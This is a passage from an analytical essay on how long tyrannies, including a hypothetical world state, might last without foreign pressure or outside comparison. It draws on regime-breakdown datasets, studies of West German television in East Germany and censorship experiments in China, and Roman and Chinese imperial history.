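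The series has no newer edition. QoG's *Regime Failure*, from a data collection at the University of Gothenburg, still carried the June 2014 version when its compilers last downloaded the series in November 2025. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) separately lists eight foreign invasions that ousted a regime in those 73 years, the last in Iraq in 2003. American forces led or gave crucial support to four of the eight, in Panama, Haiti, Afghanistan and Iraq. Vietnam drove out Pol Pot in Cambodia and Tanzania drove out Idi Amin in Uganda, both in 1979. Nigerian troops removed a junta in Sierra Leone in 1998 and restored the elected president. The remaining case, Czechoslovakia in 1968, does not support the claim that foreign armies end tyrannies, because Soviet-led armies removed a communist government that was becoming more liberal, and did so for that reason.

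### What removing foreign defeat would do to a regime's lifespan

These counts make it possible to estimate how much longer regimes would last in a world without foreign defeat. The 280 regimes were in power for a total of 4,587 country-years, and 223 of them ended, so the yearly rate at which regimes ended was

*h* = 223 / 4,587 ≈ 4.9%.

If regimes end at a constant annual rate *h*, their expected life is 1/*h*, or about 21 years, and half would be gone after about 14 years. Geddes and colleagues report a median life of 14 years, so this simple model fits the average regime well. Rates differed widely by type of regime, however, with monarchies ending at about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%.

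Now split *h* into a part that comes from inside the country and a part that comes from outside:

*h* = *h*(inside) + *h*(outside).

If the outside part makes up a share *s* of the total, removing it multiplies expected life by 1/(1 − *s*).

| Outside share of *h* | Yearly rate once it is gone | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.9% | 21 years |
| 4%, as in the counts | 4.7% | 21 years |
| one third | 3.2% | 31 years |
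| one half | 2.4% | 41 years |
| 90% | 0.5% | 206 years |
| 98% | 0.1% | about 1,000 years |

Taken at face value, the counts imply that abolishing foreign defeat would give the average autocracy less than one extra year. If outside pressure accounted for a third of all endings, removing it would lengthen the average regime's life by half, or about ten years. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but the regime would still end. Outside pressure would have to account for 98% of endings for its removal to raise a regime's expected life to a thousand years, the period Caplan had in mind when he made his 5% guess.

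However, more than half of these breakdowns put another autocracy in power, as in Iran, where a clerical dictatorship replaced the monarchy in 1979. Unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule, which often contain several regimes, had a median length of 23 years in a second data set and 28 in a third. Under the constant-rate model, that means a yearly chance of roughly 2.5% to 3% that dictatorship gives way to something freer. The first section called this chance *q* and illustrated it with a figure of 5%, which was about 2 to 2.5 percentage points too high.

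### The years before 1946

Starting the count in 1946 leaves out all earlier wars, including the Second World War, in which foreign armies brought down the governments of Germany, Italy and Japan. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) goes back to 1789 and covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states and colonies. Over that longer period, foreign force looks far more important. In the paper's ranking of thirteen ways regimes broke down, war between states comes fourth and foreign intervention fifth, both ahead of popular uprisings. Coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided are the most common.

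Regime endings caused by war between states cluster around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War. From 1880 to 1914, between 1% and 5% of existing regimes broke down each year. In the years just after each world war, the figure was close to 20%, at least four times the earlier rate. An average taken over decades without a great war will therefore miss much of the effect that foreign defeat can have.

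Djuve and colleagues include regimes of every kind, though, so their total counts democracies overthrown by conquerors as well as tyrannies overthrown by liberators. Their ranking therefore can't be read as a ranking of how tyrannies end.

Nuclear weapons are a reason to think the later period is the better guide to the present. In a 2021 Econlib post about George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan wrote that countries with nuclear weapons do not get invaded, and he ranked this among the main rules of geopolitics today. However backward North Korea becomes, its bombs let the Kim family ignore world opinion of how they govern. None of the eight governments on Marshall and Marshall's list had nuclear weapons. If Caplan is right, the best-armed tyrannies are already nearly safe from conquest, so having no foreign enemies would make a world state at most slightly safer from invasion than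 North Korea is now.

The totals also depend on where researchers end one regime and begin the next. Geddes and colleagues count Iran's monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide that period in 1941, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion, and again in 1953, when a CIA-backed coup removed the elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. For the same set of countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Dividing regimes more finely adds cases of foreign interference, but some of them, like the 1953 coup, made the country less free.

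### Foreign pressure behind coups, elections and uprisings

All these counts classify a regime's end by its final event, which is their most serious weakness. If a regime loses a war and its angry citizens then remove it, its end is recorded as an uprising or an election. Marshall and Marshall file Argentina in 1982 under resignations for poor performance. They file Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 under rebel victories, although NATO aircraft supported the Libyan rebels and disabled the convoy in which Muammar Gaddafi was trying to escape, and French and United Nations forces took part in Ivory Coast. Four of their fourteen entries for rebel victories mention foreign forces fighting on the rebels' side or an attack launched from a neighbouring country. If the same proportion holds among the insurgencies in the table, the foreign share rises from 4% to about 6%.

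Coups and uprisings are much bigger categories, so they matter more here. Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller argued in *War and the Fate of Regimes* (1992) that people hold governments responsible for the results of their foreign policies, so international wars can lead to violent changes of regime that begin at home. Argentina fits this, except that its change of regime was not violent. The overthrow of Egypt's king by army officers in 1952 is a weaker example. Many Egyptians were angry that Britain controlled the Suez Canal and felt that their government had failed to defend their interests. The officers picked a moment when few people would fight for the king. This could be called foreign pressure, but the officers might well have acted a few years later without it.

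Foreign states also influence how regimes end by means other than war. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think that the changed aims of Western powers after the Cold War almost certainly helped to make autocrats less likely to fall by coup. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10% by the time they wrote. Many dictatorships also began to let opposition parties compete in elections, and coup attempts are rarer where the opposition can do so. Foreign governments may therefore have contributed even where an election ended a dictatorship in the 1990s.

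Foreign enemies also endanger a ruler through his own army, because he needs capable officers to fight them and capable officers can overthrow him. Geddes and colleagues report that many dictators set up a separate armed force of loyalists, recruited from their own party, region or ethnic group, so that a coup by the regular army is more likely to fail. With that protection, they interfere more in the regular army. Among dictators who had not yet meddled with promotions, the yearly chance of starting to do so was about 5% without a loyalist force and almost 10% with one. For a first purge of senior officers, the figures were 2.5% and 3.8%.

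Promoting officers for loyalty and purging the doubtful ones is a poor way to prepare for a war, so a foreign rival forces a ruler to tolerate officers who may bring him down. This is a military version of Caplan's dilemma. A ruler with no foreign enemies could promote and purge with less to fear. If that let a world ruler halve the number of coups, the fall in coups and the absence of foreign imposition would together cut *h* by about 21% and raise expected life from 21 years to 26. Coups would still be a danger, because he would need armed men to put down rebellions, and about half of all coup attempts now succeed.

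A generous count, which attributes every foreign imposition, dissolved state and insurgency in the table to outside pressure, gives a total of 14%. To reach a third, outside pressure would also have to be decisive in more than a fifth of the coups, elections, uprisings and changes by insiders. That is believable, since the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe, including East Germany, followed the loss of Soviet protection, and Argentina's generals would probably have stayed in power longer if they had won their war. To reach 98%, outside pressure would have to be decisive in nearly all of them. Dictators fall out with their generals, wreck their economies and lose elections they expected to win, and it would be very odd if almost none of this could happen without foreigners. A share between a tenth and a half seems defensible, which is well short of what the first premise needs.

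### What foreign armies leave behind

Foreign defeat is also limited as a cure for tyranny because the government that follows may be no better. The Peace Research Institute Oslo notes in its account of a book by Alexander Downes that the Allies succeeded in changing the regimes of Germany, Japan and Italy, at great cost. In Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, the United States and its allies removed the regimes easily but struggled to replace them. American-backed forces drove out the Taliban in 2001, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

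*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2021) collects the cases of foreign-imposed regime change over the past two centuries. It finds that such interventions make civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely in the target country, and do not reduce the chance of conflict between the target and the intervening state. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, countries where foreigners replaced the regime saw little democratic gain on average, compared with similar countries that were left alone. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by authoritarian states. The summary recommends that intervening powers concentrate on institutions, because replacing leaders achieves little.

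The postwar figures show the same pattern. Fewer than one in five autocracies that ended by force became democracies, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues count invasions, coups, uprisings and insurgencies together as force. Some of this gap must come from the kind of regime that has to be forced out, since a dictator who controls everything himself rarely negotiates and leaves few working institutions behind.

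So foreign defeat adds less to *q* than to *h*. Removing Pol Pot was an enormous good, even though Vietnam chose the government that replaced him, because almost any successor would have killed fewer people. But it rid Cambodians of one regime without ending dictatorship.

### Foreign enemies that help rulers stay

Foreign states can also keep a tyranny in power. Geddes and colleagues attribute the spread of military regimes during the Cold War partly to American and Soviet support for useful dictators. If a patron withdraws its support, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe, the regime it supported may fall quickly. A world state could not fall this way because it would have no foreign patron, but it would also have no outside support to draw on.

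Herb Kahler commented that would-be despots need a foreign threat to justify extraordinary powers. Orwell made a similar point earlier in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian superstates sustain one another by fighting forever without any of them winning. But according to the novel's fictional treatise on the system, war in earlier times had the opposite effect, because it kept rulers in touch with reality: "While wars could be won or lost, no ruling class could be completely irresponsible." In his post on the novel, Caplan called the passage overstated but insightful. He also argued that totalitarian regimes preserve their power by making their subjects fear vicious enemies abroad. This is in tension with his view that a totalitarian world government would be the most durable kind, since it would have no such enemies.

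A global authority with no foreign enemies might use internal ones instead. A reader of the post, John Alcorn, replied that totalitarian regimes also rule through fear of enemies within. Stalin's purges show how far that can go. An authority whose job was to find hidden AI projects would have internal enemies from the start, some of them real. Still, internal enemies are less convenient, because a government that never catches them begins to look incompetent, whereas it can blame a foreign state for decades.

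Rulers who need enemies sometimes start wars that destroy them. Research that Geddes and colleagues cite finds that dictators who fear punishment after losing office are more likely to go to war. In dictatorships where one man controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders who lost power faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. The same fear can prolong a war. In the First World War, German and Russian leaders fought on after they realised they were losing, apparently because they feared what would happen to them out of office. Hitler and the Argentine generals began the wars that ended their rule. A world tyrant would have no other country to attack, so could not lose power this way.

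These opposite effects mean that the split between inside and outside needs a third term. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which regimes would end if there were no other states, *b* the amount that foreign pressure adds, and *c* the amount that foreign patrons and foreign enemies take away:

*h* = *a* + *b* − *c*.

Suppose that *a* is 4%, *b* is 2% and *c* is 1%, so that *h* is 5% and a regime can expect to last 20 years. If there were no other states, the foreign pressure behind *b* would disappear, but so would the patrons and enemies behind *c*. That leaves 4%, or 25 years. Subtracting only *b* would give 3% and overestimate the regime's expected life at 33 years. If *c* were larger than *b*, a tyranny with nothing outside it would fall sooner than the ones we know. Counts of how regimes ended can give some idea of *b* but cannot give *c*, which consists of endings that never happened.

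## Seeing that others live more freely: what outside comparison does

Most East Germans watched West German television almost every evening. Many writers have concluded that seeing a richer, freer country next door helped bring down the East German government, and Somin explains the end of the Soviet bloc similarly. The effect of outside comparison is harder to measure than that of emigration or foreign defeat, because people can change their minds about a government without doing anything historians can count. Researchers have measured parts of it, though, and some results are the opposite of what those writers expected.

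### A neighbour as a yardstick

Economists call the basic mechanism *yardstick competition*. Citizens can see how well they live, but they often can't tell whether a bad year is their ruler's fault or bad luck. If a neighbouring country had the same luck, its results help them tell the difference. Pierre Salmon explored this idea for competing governments in 1987. In *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), Besley and Case built it into a model of elections and tested the model using data from American states for 1960 to 1988.

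Suppose household incomes grow 5% in an ordinary year under an honest ruler. Bad luck, such as a drought, lowers that growth by 3 percentage points, and so does theft by a corrupt ruler.

| | Ordinary year | Unlucky year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ruler | 5% | 2% |
| Corrupt ruler | 2% | −1% |

Citizens who see 2% growth don't know whether they have an honest ruler in an unlucky year or a thief in an ordinary one. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do. Citizens can learn more from a neighbouring country that had the same luck. If it grew by 5%, which only an honest ruler in an ordinary year can achieve, the ruler at home is a thief. If its incomes shrank by 1%, the year was unlucky and the ruler at home is honest. If it also grew by 2%, the citizens still can't tell whether their ruler is honest, because either both rulers are honest or both are thieves. A corrupt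 ruler is therefore safer with a corrupt neighbour than with an honest one.

Two countries rarely have exactly the same luck. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise their luck is unrelated. When citizens see 2% at home and 5% next door, the probability that their own ruler is corrupt is

(1 + *r*)/2.

If *r* is 1, they can be certain. If it is 0.6, the probability is 80%, and if it is zero, the neighbour's success is no evidence. A government can therefore let its people know that foreigners are richer, provided it persuades them that *r* is low. Cuba's leaders have blamed shortages on the American embargo for decades. East Germany's leaders had a harder task, because East and West Germans shared a language and, until 1945, a history.

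Besley and Case found in the American data that taxes in neighbouring states affected both an incumbent's chance of re-election and the taxes he set. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Tax policy and yardstick voting* (2006) mentions research on British local elections between 1979 and 1990 that found no sign of voters comparing their taxes with those of neighbouring areas. Governments may also copy their neighbours' taxes for other reasons, such as competing for taxpayers who could move.

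The theory predicts that only politicians seeking re-election will respond to the yardstick. A dictator doesn't depend on winning elections, so proof that he is a thief endangers him only if his subjects can act on it or if the people who run the state for him become unwilling to continue.

### Costs that every country bears

Comparison is also no help in judging a cost that falls equally on everyone. Write a country's growth as

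growth = 5 − *t* − *s* − *b*,

where *t* is what the ruler steals, *s* is what bad luck costs, and *b* is the common burden from the section on emigration. If two countries have the same luck, the difference between them is

growth at home − growth next door = *t*(next door) − *t*(at home).

The yardstick is useful because it cancels out luck, but it also cancels out *b*. Suppose a worldwide rule lowers every country's result by 2 points. In an ordinary year, a thief at home now delivers 0% and an honest neighbour 3%. The gap is still 3 points, so citizens can still catch the thief. But they can't learn from the neighbour whether the rule was worth 2 points, because the neighbour lost them too.

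People under a shared rule could compare the present with the years before it, although luck may have changed in the meantime. They could also look at a country that refused to join. It would grow by 5% while honest governments elsewhere managed 3%, and the gap would show the cost of the rule. But if the rule protects the whole world from a disaster, the country that refused is protected too, without giving up any growth. A country that kept making ozone-destroying chemicals after the Montreal Protocol might have looked slightly better off than its neighbours, even though their restraint was protecting its people from the sun. Comparing themselves with such a country would therefore show people what the rule costs but not how it benefits them. Under a worldwide ban on advanced AI that nobody evaded, there would be no such country to look at, so people could not see whether the technology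 would have helped or harmed them.

### Western television in East Germany

Distance and terrain kept most West German broadcasts out of the district around Dresden, in the south-east of East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap in reception as a natural experiment. Their data came from 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, whom a state youth-research institute surveyed between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district 64% of respondents never watched Western television, compared with 2% in the seven other districts, where 65% watched every day.

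Kern and Hainmueller compared areas with good and poor reception rather than viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Good reception raised the share of people who watched at all by about 66 percentage points. If attitudes differ between the two areas by 0.14 points on some scale, the effect on people who watched only because they had good reception is about 0.14/0.66, or 0.21 points. The method assumes that Dresden differed from the other districts only in its reception. Dresden did resemble them on most social and economic measures and in the 1946 elections, before television arrived. Few people can have moved for a better signal, since East Germans moved between counties only about once in a lifetime.

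Western television made East Germans more favourable to their regime, raising agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by roughly 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. The most likely reason is that people watched it for entertainment. Access raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Western television may also have made West Germany less attractive by showing its unemployment and crime, but that effect was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

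Applications to emigrate show the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television produced about 6 new applications per thousand residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with at least partial reception produced fewer than 3. The comparison covers only 16 counties, and each approved departure prompted further applications, so a small early difference could have grown by itself. But the regime's officials also came to see Western television as calming. In the 1960s youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s local party officials in the town of Weissenberg were pleading to keep an illegal satellite dish, arguing that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. These officials had a motive to exaggerate, because they wanted to avoid a fight with the whole town. The Politburo, the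 party's top committee, legalised almost all private dishes in August 1988.

Fifteen months later the Wall was open. Television had not saved the regime, and may have harmed it in its last months. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) combines 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with the daily content of West German news. In 1989 the state news hid or distorted the emigration crisis. Viewers who could check it against Western reports strongly disapproved, while people without Western reception had less chance to notice. The ratings measure anger at the news programmes, not willingness to march.

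Researchers disagree about whether West German television contributed to the marches themselves. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, studied 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, using police and secret-police records and published accounts. After allowing for more than twenty differences between counties, they found that access to Western television made no difference to the likelihood of protest. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier solo article, described in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Grdešić (2014), in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, looked at changes over time instead and found that West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the revolution's first phase.

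Both results could be right. If viewers passed the news on to friends in places with poor reception, broadcasts could have encouraged protest everywhere and left no difference between counties. But coverage also rises when journalists expect trouble, so the pattern over time doesn't prove that television caused the protests.

None of these studies measures the effect of West Germany's existence. The comparison between districts isolates the effect of West German programmes, which people in Dresden lacked. But people in Dresden still knew that West Germans were richer and could travel. Both groups of East Germans could therefore compare their lives with those in a freer country, which nobody could do in a world without one.

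### Visits from the other side

Talking with foreigners may affect people more than watching foreign television does. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make it easier for West Germans to visit, especially in districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this border zone with districts just outside it. Those inside received 13.5% more Western visitors. They had 25% more days of protest in 1989, and the former Communist party's vote share there was 9.6% lower in the free election of March 1990. The effect on voting lasted nearly a decade.

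Every district in the comparison could receive Western television, so television cannot explain the gap. The two groups had also voted alike in 1946 and protested alike in the 1953 uprising, before the policy began. The effect on protest is surprisingly large for a modest difference in visits, even over seventeen years, and some other advantage of the border zone may have contributed. Still, visitors could answer questions, and people probably believed a cousin who complained about his rent more readily than a broadcaster. Stegmann's result is the best evidence here that contact with a freer society weakened ordinary people's support for a tyranny.

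### What students in Beijing did with uncensored news

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group a free tool for bypassing China's internet censorship for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read Western news, partly through quizzes with small cash prizes.

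Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tool. Those who did spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, led by Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Like the young East Germans, they mostly wanted other things from the outside world.

The encouraged students read the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* for nearly six minutes a week during the quizzes, and they stayed interested after the prizes stopped. About 23% of them later paid to keep their access. They grew more sceptical of their government and more pessimistic about the economy. Chen and Yang ranked all the students by knowledge and attitudes, and found that the programme had moved its median member from the 47th percentile to the 55th. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford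 research centre, reports that trust in the government was 21.3% lower among these students and that they were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. They were no more likely to plan a protest. Foreign news had made them more willing to leave, which may not be much of a threat to a government that can let discontented people emigrate.

The news also spread slowly. If a student had learned of a censored event, his roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive free access for a much larger share of students, because so few would use it for news. If every student were also encouraged to do so, nearly all would become informed.

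Much of what these students learned was about China itself, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Foreign countries mattered because journalists there could publish what Chinese editors could not, and this would have been valuable even if life there had been no better than in China. A world state could stop such publishing everywhere at once.

### When the truth about foreigners helps the ruler

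Accurate comparison can help a government whose people think life abroad is better than it is. *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (Huang 2015) found that many Chinese people overestimated foreign life in this way. Stories circulating at the time included a television host's claim that a mobile phone plan in Los Angeles cost $9.90 a year.

In a 2012 online experiment reported in Huang (2021), *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”*, Chinese internet users answered factual questions about incomes, life expectancy and public safety in rich countries, and a randomly chosen group then saw the correct answers to those they got wrong. People who had overestimated foreign prosperity thought worse of China than others did. Seeing the correct answers raised their view of China's situation, prospects and political system by about nine percentage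 points, back to the level of people with balanced beliefs. Underestimating foreign prosperity made no clear difference.

Foreign journalism can have the same effect. Huang and a colleague, Yao-Yuan Yeh, asked people to choose articles they wanted to read, then gave the chosen articles to only some of them. Readers and non-readers had made the same choice, so the difference between them afterwards came from the reading. The articles often improved people's view of China, because Western newspapers described their own countries more soberly than Chinese rumour did.

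By March 2020 Chinese misperceptions had changed direction. Huang asked more than 2,000 people how well the world thought of China, and over 61% overestimated its popularity on all six questions. In the median country in North America and western Europe, 35% of people viewed China favourably, but 83% of respondents guessed a higher figure. Learning the true figures lowered respondents' view of China by 5.6 points.

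These experiments are consistent with the Beijing one because they gave people different information. Chen and Yang's students read about what their government had done, while Huang's respondents learned how rich or how friendly foreigners were. In yardstick terms, people respond to the gap they think exists between their country and others, and accurate figures can make that gap seem wider or narrower. China's rapid growth also narrowed the actual gap. A tyranny that makes its people richer may be less threatened by information from abroad than its censors think.

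### Foreign media in North Korea

North Korea allows far less in, but people there still watch South Korean dramas in secret, as a defector, Lee (2026), discusses in an *Ask a North Korean* column. Surveys of refugees can help show how these dramas circulate, but they are a poor guide to how the dramas affect loyalty. Kern and Hainmueller raise this difficulty about Cold War interviews with travellers and émigrés. Soviet citizens who listened to Radio Liberty, an American-backed station, almost certainly had different politics from other people before they tuned in. The problem is worse with surveys of North Korean refugees, because they leave out everyone who stayed. A refugee who loved South Korean dramas may have fled because of them, or may have watched them because she already wanted to leave.

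The government's own choices are easier to observe. *North Korean state TV turns to Disney's 'Frozen II' for English lessons* (Chung, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 a state channel broadcast about seven minutes of the film in English to teach vocabulary. The government was still cracking down on foreign media at the time. A state that has to deal with foreigners needs people who speak English, so this is a small instance of Caplan's dilemma. But an animated fairy tale doesn't show viewers how Americans live. Rulers can import useful or amusing parts of foreign culture and leave out whatever invites comparison.

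### Whether Soviet leaders stopped believing

Caplan's argument depends on a few people at the top, whom none of these surveys reached. The late Soviet leadership is the obvious test, and it offers some support for his argument. Mikhail Gorbachev toured Canadian farms in 1983, two years before he took power. His host, the Soviet ambassador Alexander Yakovlev, had spent a decade in Canada and later became Gorbachev's main ally in loosening censorship. Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket in 1989 and wrote afterwards that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people, but by then reform was well under way and he was already in opposition.

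Soviet leaders had seen America before without losing faith in their own system. Nikita Khrushchev toured it in 1959, and two years later his party adopted a programme that promised to overtake American output per head by 1970. The Soviet economy was growing fast, so he could believe the gap would soon close. By Gorbachev's time the date had passed and the gap remained. The party had chosen the measure itself, which made the failure hard to blame on bad luck. It seems reasonable to credit outside comparison with much of the leaders' wish for reform.

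Leaders can want reform without being willing to give up power. China's leaders also knew that the West was richer. Deng Xiaoping had worked in France as a young man and toured the United States in 1979. He abandoned much of Mao's economic doctrine, but in 1989 his government still sent the army into Beijing, where soldiers shot protesters.

Caplan himself explains that unwillingness in Moscow differently, by the kind of people who rise to power. In a later Econlib post he argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, whereas an established regime attracts "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists". He thinks Gorbachev was one of these opportunists and did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the system. A reader, KevinDC, had suggested a related mechanism, in which the first dictator removes every rival who is nearly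 as ruthless as himself, so a milder person succeeds him. Caplan speculates that Deng lost his revolutionary faith because Red Guards, Mao's young militants, had crippled his son.

These explanations involve no foreign country. If they are right, cautious careerists would also come to run a totalitarian world government within two or three generations. Caplan could answer that such people endanger a regime only after it starts reforming, and that without richer rivals they would see no need for reform. That is a fair reply, and may be the strongest point in favour of his dilemma. Leaders of a stagnant world economy could compare it only with the past. But they could still notice empty shops, unpaid soldiers and failed harvests, and a careerist might risk reform for any of those reasons.

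Experience abroad doesn't always make future leaders more liberal, either. Stegmann cites cross-country research by Antonio Spilimbergo, which found that people who had studied abroad promoted democracy at home only if they had studied in democracies. Huang reports that many Chinese students become more nationalistic overseas. He suspects that the students most likely to go already admire the West, and so can be the most disappointed by it.

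### How democracy spreads between neighbours

Outside influence appears stronger in comparisons of whole countries. Daniel Brinks and Michael Coppedge found in 2006 that countries tended to move towards the average level of democracy among bordering states. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward found that year that a country's chances of becoming democratic depended heavily on its neighbours. This influence can work in either direction, so a free country among dictatorships is also at risk of becoming less free.

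Neighbouring countries resemble one another for many reasons besides comparison. They trade with one another, suffer the same recessions and often depend on the same great power. The communist governments of eastern Europe all lost Soviet protection at once, and would probably have fallen at about the same time even if their peoples had known little about one another.

People also learn from neighbours who are no freer than they are. Tunisia was a dictatorship when its people drove out their president in January 2011. Egyptians rose against their own president days later because they had learned that a president could fall, not because they envied the way Tunisians lived. Such news can also travel between cities within one state, so a successful revolt in one province of a world state could still encourage the next, unless the government kept the news from getting out. China's censors appear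 to take such news more seriously than foreign prosperity, since research that Stegmann cites finds that they concentrate on removing material about collective action.

### When comparison threatens a ruler

Comparison weakens a tyranny most when people see a large gap, cannot blame it on luck, and have some way to act on it. East Germans met all three conditions only in 1989, when they could leave or march. They had known about the gap for forty years, so that knowledge cannot explain why the regime fell when it did. It does help explain why, once they could vote freely, three quarters of them chose parties that wanted to join West Germany. Comparison may influence what people build after a tyranny more than it influences when the tyranny falls.

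While people have no way to act, foreign media are more likely to entertain them, and may even make the waiting easier. Comparison with a neighbouring country helps the ruler when that country is in trouble. Huang found that knowing about political instability abroad can make Chinese people more satisfied with their own country. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese state media dwelt on other governments' failures and suppressed discussion of China's own mistakes. In the example of the two rulers, the thief delivers 2% growth in an ordinary year. If a disaster that hits only the neighbour cuts its growth to −1%, and people wrongly assume that both countries had the same luck, they will conclude that the thief is honest.

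A ruler without neighbours would lose these bad examples, which help him justify his rule, as well as the good ones that embarrass him. He would also lose his foreign enemies, including those who were useful to him. He could still point to the disorder that came before him, as many dictators do, but fewer people would remember it each year.

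## Regimes that had no freer neighbour, or no neighbour at all

No government has ever ruled the whole world, so nobody has seen how long a tyranny with nothing outside it would last. Among the closest cases are the Roman and Chinese emperors, who governed most of the world their subjects knew, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who closed Japan for more than two centuries. If the third premise is right that nothing inside a territory can replace outside pressure, these regimes should have been very hard to bring down.

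### Rome

Gibbon observed that a fugitive from a Roman emperor in the first two centuries AD had almost nowhere to go. The only neighbour of comparable strength was Parthia, which was also a monarchy. Yet emperors lived in constant danger from the people around them. The risk analyst Joseph Saleh calculated that 62% of the 69 rulers of the unified empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, died violently (Georgia Tech, 2020). That is about 43 men, or about one every ten years. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers a longer list of 175 emperors and also finds that most died by assassination, suicide or in battle. It nevertheless describes the empire's political institutions as resilient.

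In AD 41 officers of the imperial guard killed the emperor Caligula, and some senators proposed to restore the republic. The guard preferred Caligula's uncle Claudius, and the senators soon gave way. Augustus had taken sole power about seventy years earlier, so hardly anyone alive remembered a working republic, and no neighbouring power offered an example of one. Few people therefore had any idea of what could replace rule by an emperor.

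Roman emperors ruled for some five hundred years in the west and nearly fifteen hundred in the east. Civil wars and invasions wore down the western empire until a general deposed its last emperor in 476. The eastern empire lasted until the Ottomans conquered Constantinople in 1453. Foreigners did much to end both empires, which fits the argument, but this took centuries.

Rome also acquired new neighbours when parts of the empire broke away. In 260 a general set up a separate empire in Gaul, and the rulers of Palmyra, in Syria, later took over much of the east. Rome had reconquered both by 274. Even so, a universal state can gain a foreign neighbour if rebels hold part of its territory.

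### The Qin, which lasted fourteen years

In 221 BC the king of Qin conquered the last of six rival kingdoms and became the First Emperor of a unified China. Nomads still lived to the north and other peoples to the south, but no state nearby was both freer and strong enough to threaten him. His subjects no longer had rival kingdoms to compare with his, but they could still compare his rule with the past. In 213 BC, according to the later historian Sima Qian, his chancellor tried to stop this by having the chronicles of the conquered kingdoms burned and demanding death for anyone who used the past to criticise the present.

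The First Emperor died in 210 BC. Two courtiers put a younger son on the throne after forging an order for the eldest to kill himself. The next year, in Sima Qian's account, rain delayed a party of conscripts on their way to a frontier post. Lateness and rebellion were both punishable by death, so their leaders, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, chose to rebel. The story may be propaganda from the next dynasty, since legal texts from a Qin tomb set only reprimands and fines for labourers who turned up late. If it is true, the regime had punished small offences so harshly that revolt carried no extra risk.

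Chen and Wu never reached the capital. Liu Bang, a former patrol officer, founded the next dynasty, the Han. Wang stresses in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?* that rebels like Liu knew how the state worked. As soon as Liu's troops entered the capital, his adviser Xiao He, once a magistrate's secretary, seized the palace maps.

The Qin shows that a regime can fall quickly without a freer neighbour. It fell sooner than the average modern autocracy, and foreigners had almost nothing to do with it. But many of the rebels had grown up in the conquered kingdoms, and they revived the kingdoms' names as they fought. Their memories partly gave them the comparison that a neighbour might have provided, and after two or three generations those memories would have faded. The rebellion also led to another autocracy, under the milder Han emperors, who ruled for most of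 the next four centuries.

### How Chinese emperors lost their thrones

Wang counted 282 emperors in 49 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and 1911. The dynasties lasted 70 years on average, ranging from less than a year to 289 years for the Tang. Wang sorted the emperors by how their reigns ended.

| What ended the reign | Emperors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 152 | 54% |
| Murder, deposition or pressure by elites | 76 | 27% |
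| Civil war | 32 | 11% |
| Foreign war | 7 | 2% |
| Murder by a son or concubine | 6 | 2% |
| Other causes, including poisonous elixirs of immortality | 9 | 3% |

Other people forced out or killed 121 of these emperors, 7 of them (6%) through foreign war. That is close to the 4% share of foreign imposition among modern autocracies. But the 6% figure understates what foreigners did, because a conquest that removes one emperor can also end a dynasty. The Mongols destroyed the Song in 1279, and the Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and then conquered the rest of China. Wang also says that the leaders of peasant revolts never won the throne, though Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming, was born a peasant and is at least a partial exception.

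China was also often divided, judging by Wang's figures. Forty-nine dynasties averaging 70 years make 3,430 years of rule, but only 2,131 years passed between the first and the last. On average, about 1.6 dynasties must have been in power at once, so many of these emperors had Chinese rivals as neighbours. As in Rome, new neighbouring states repeatedly formed from the empire's own territory.

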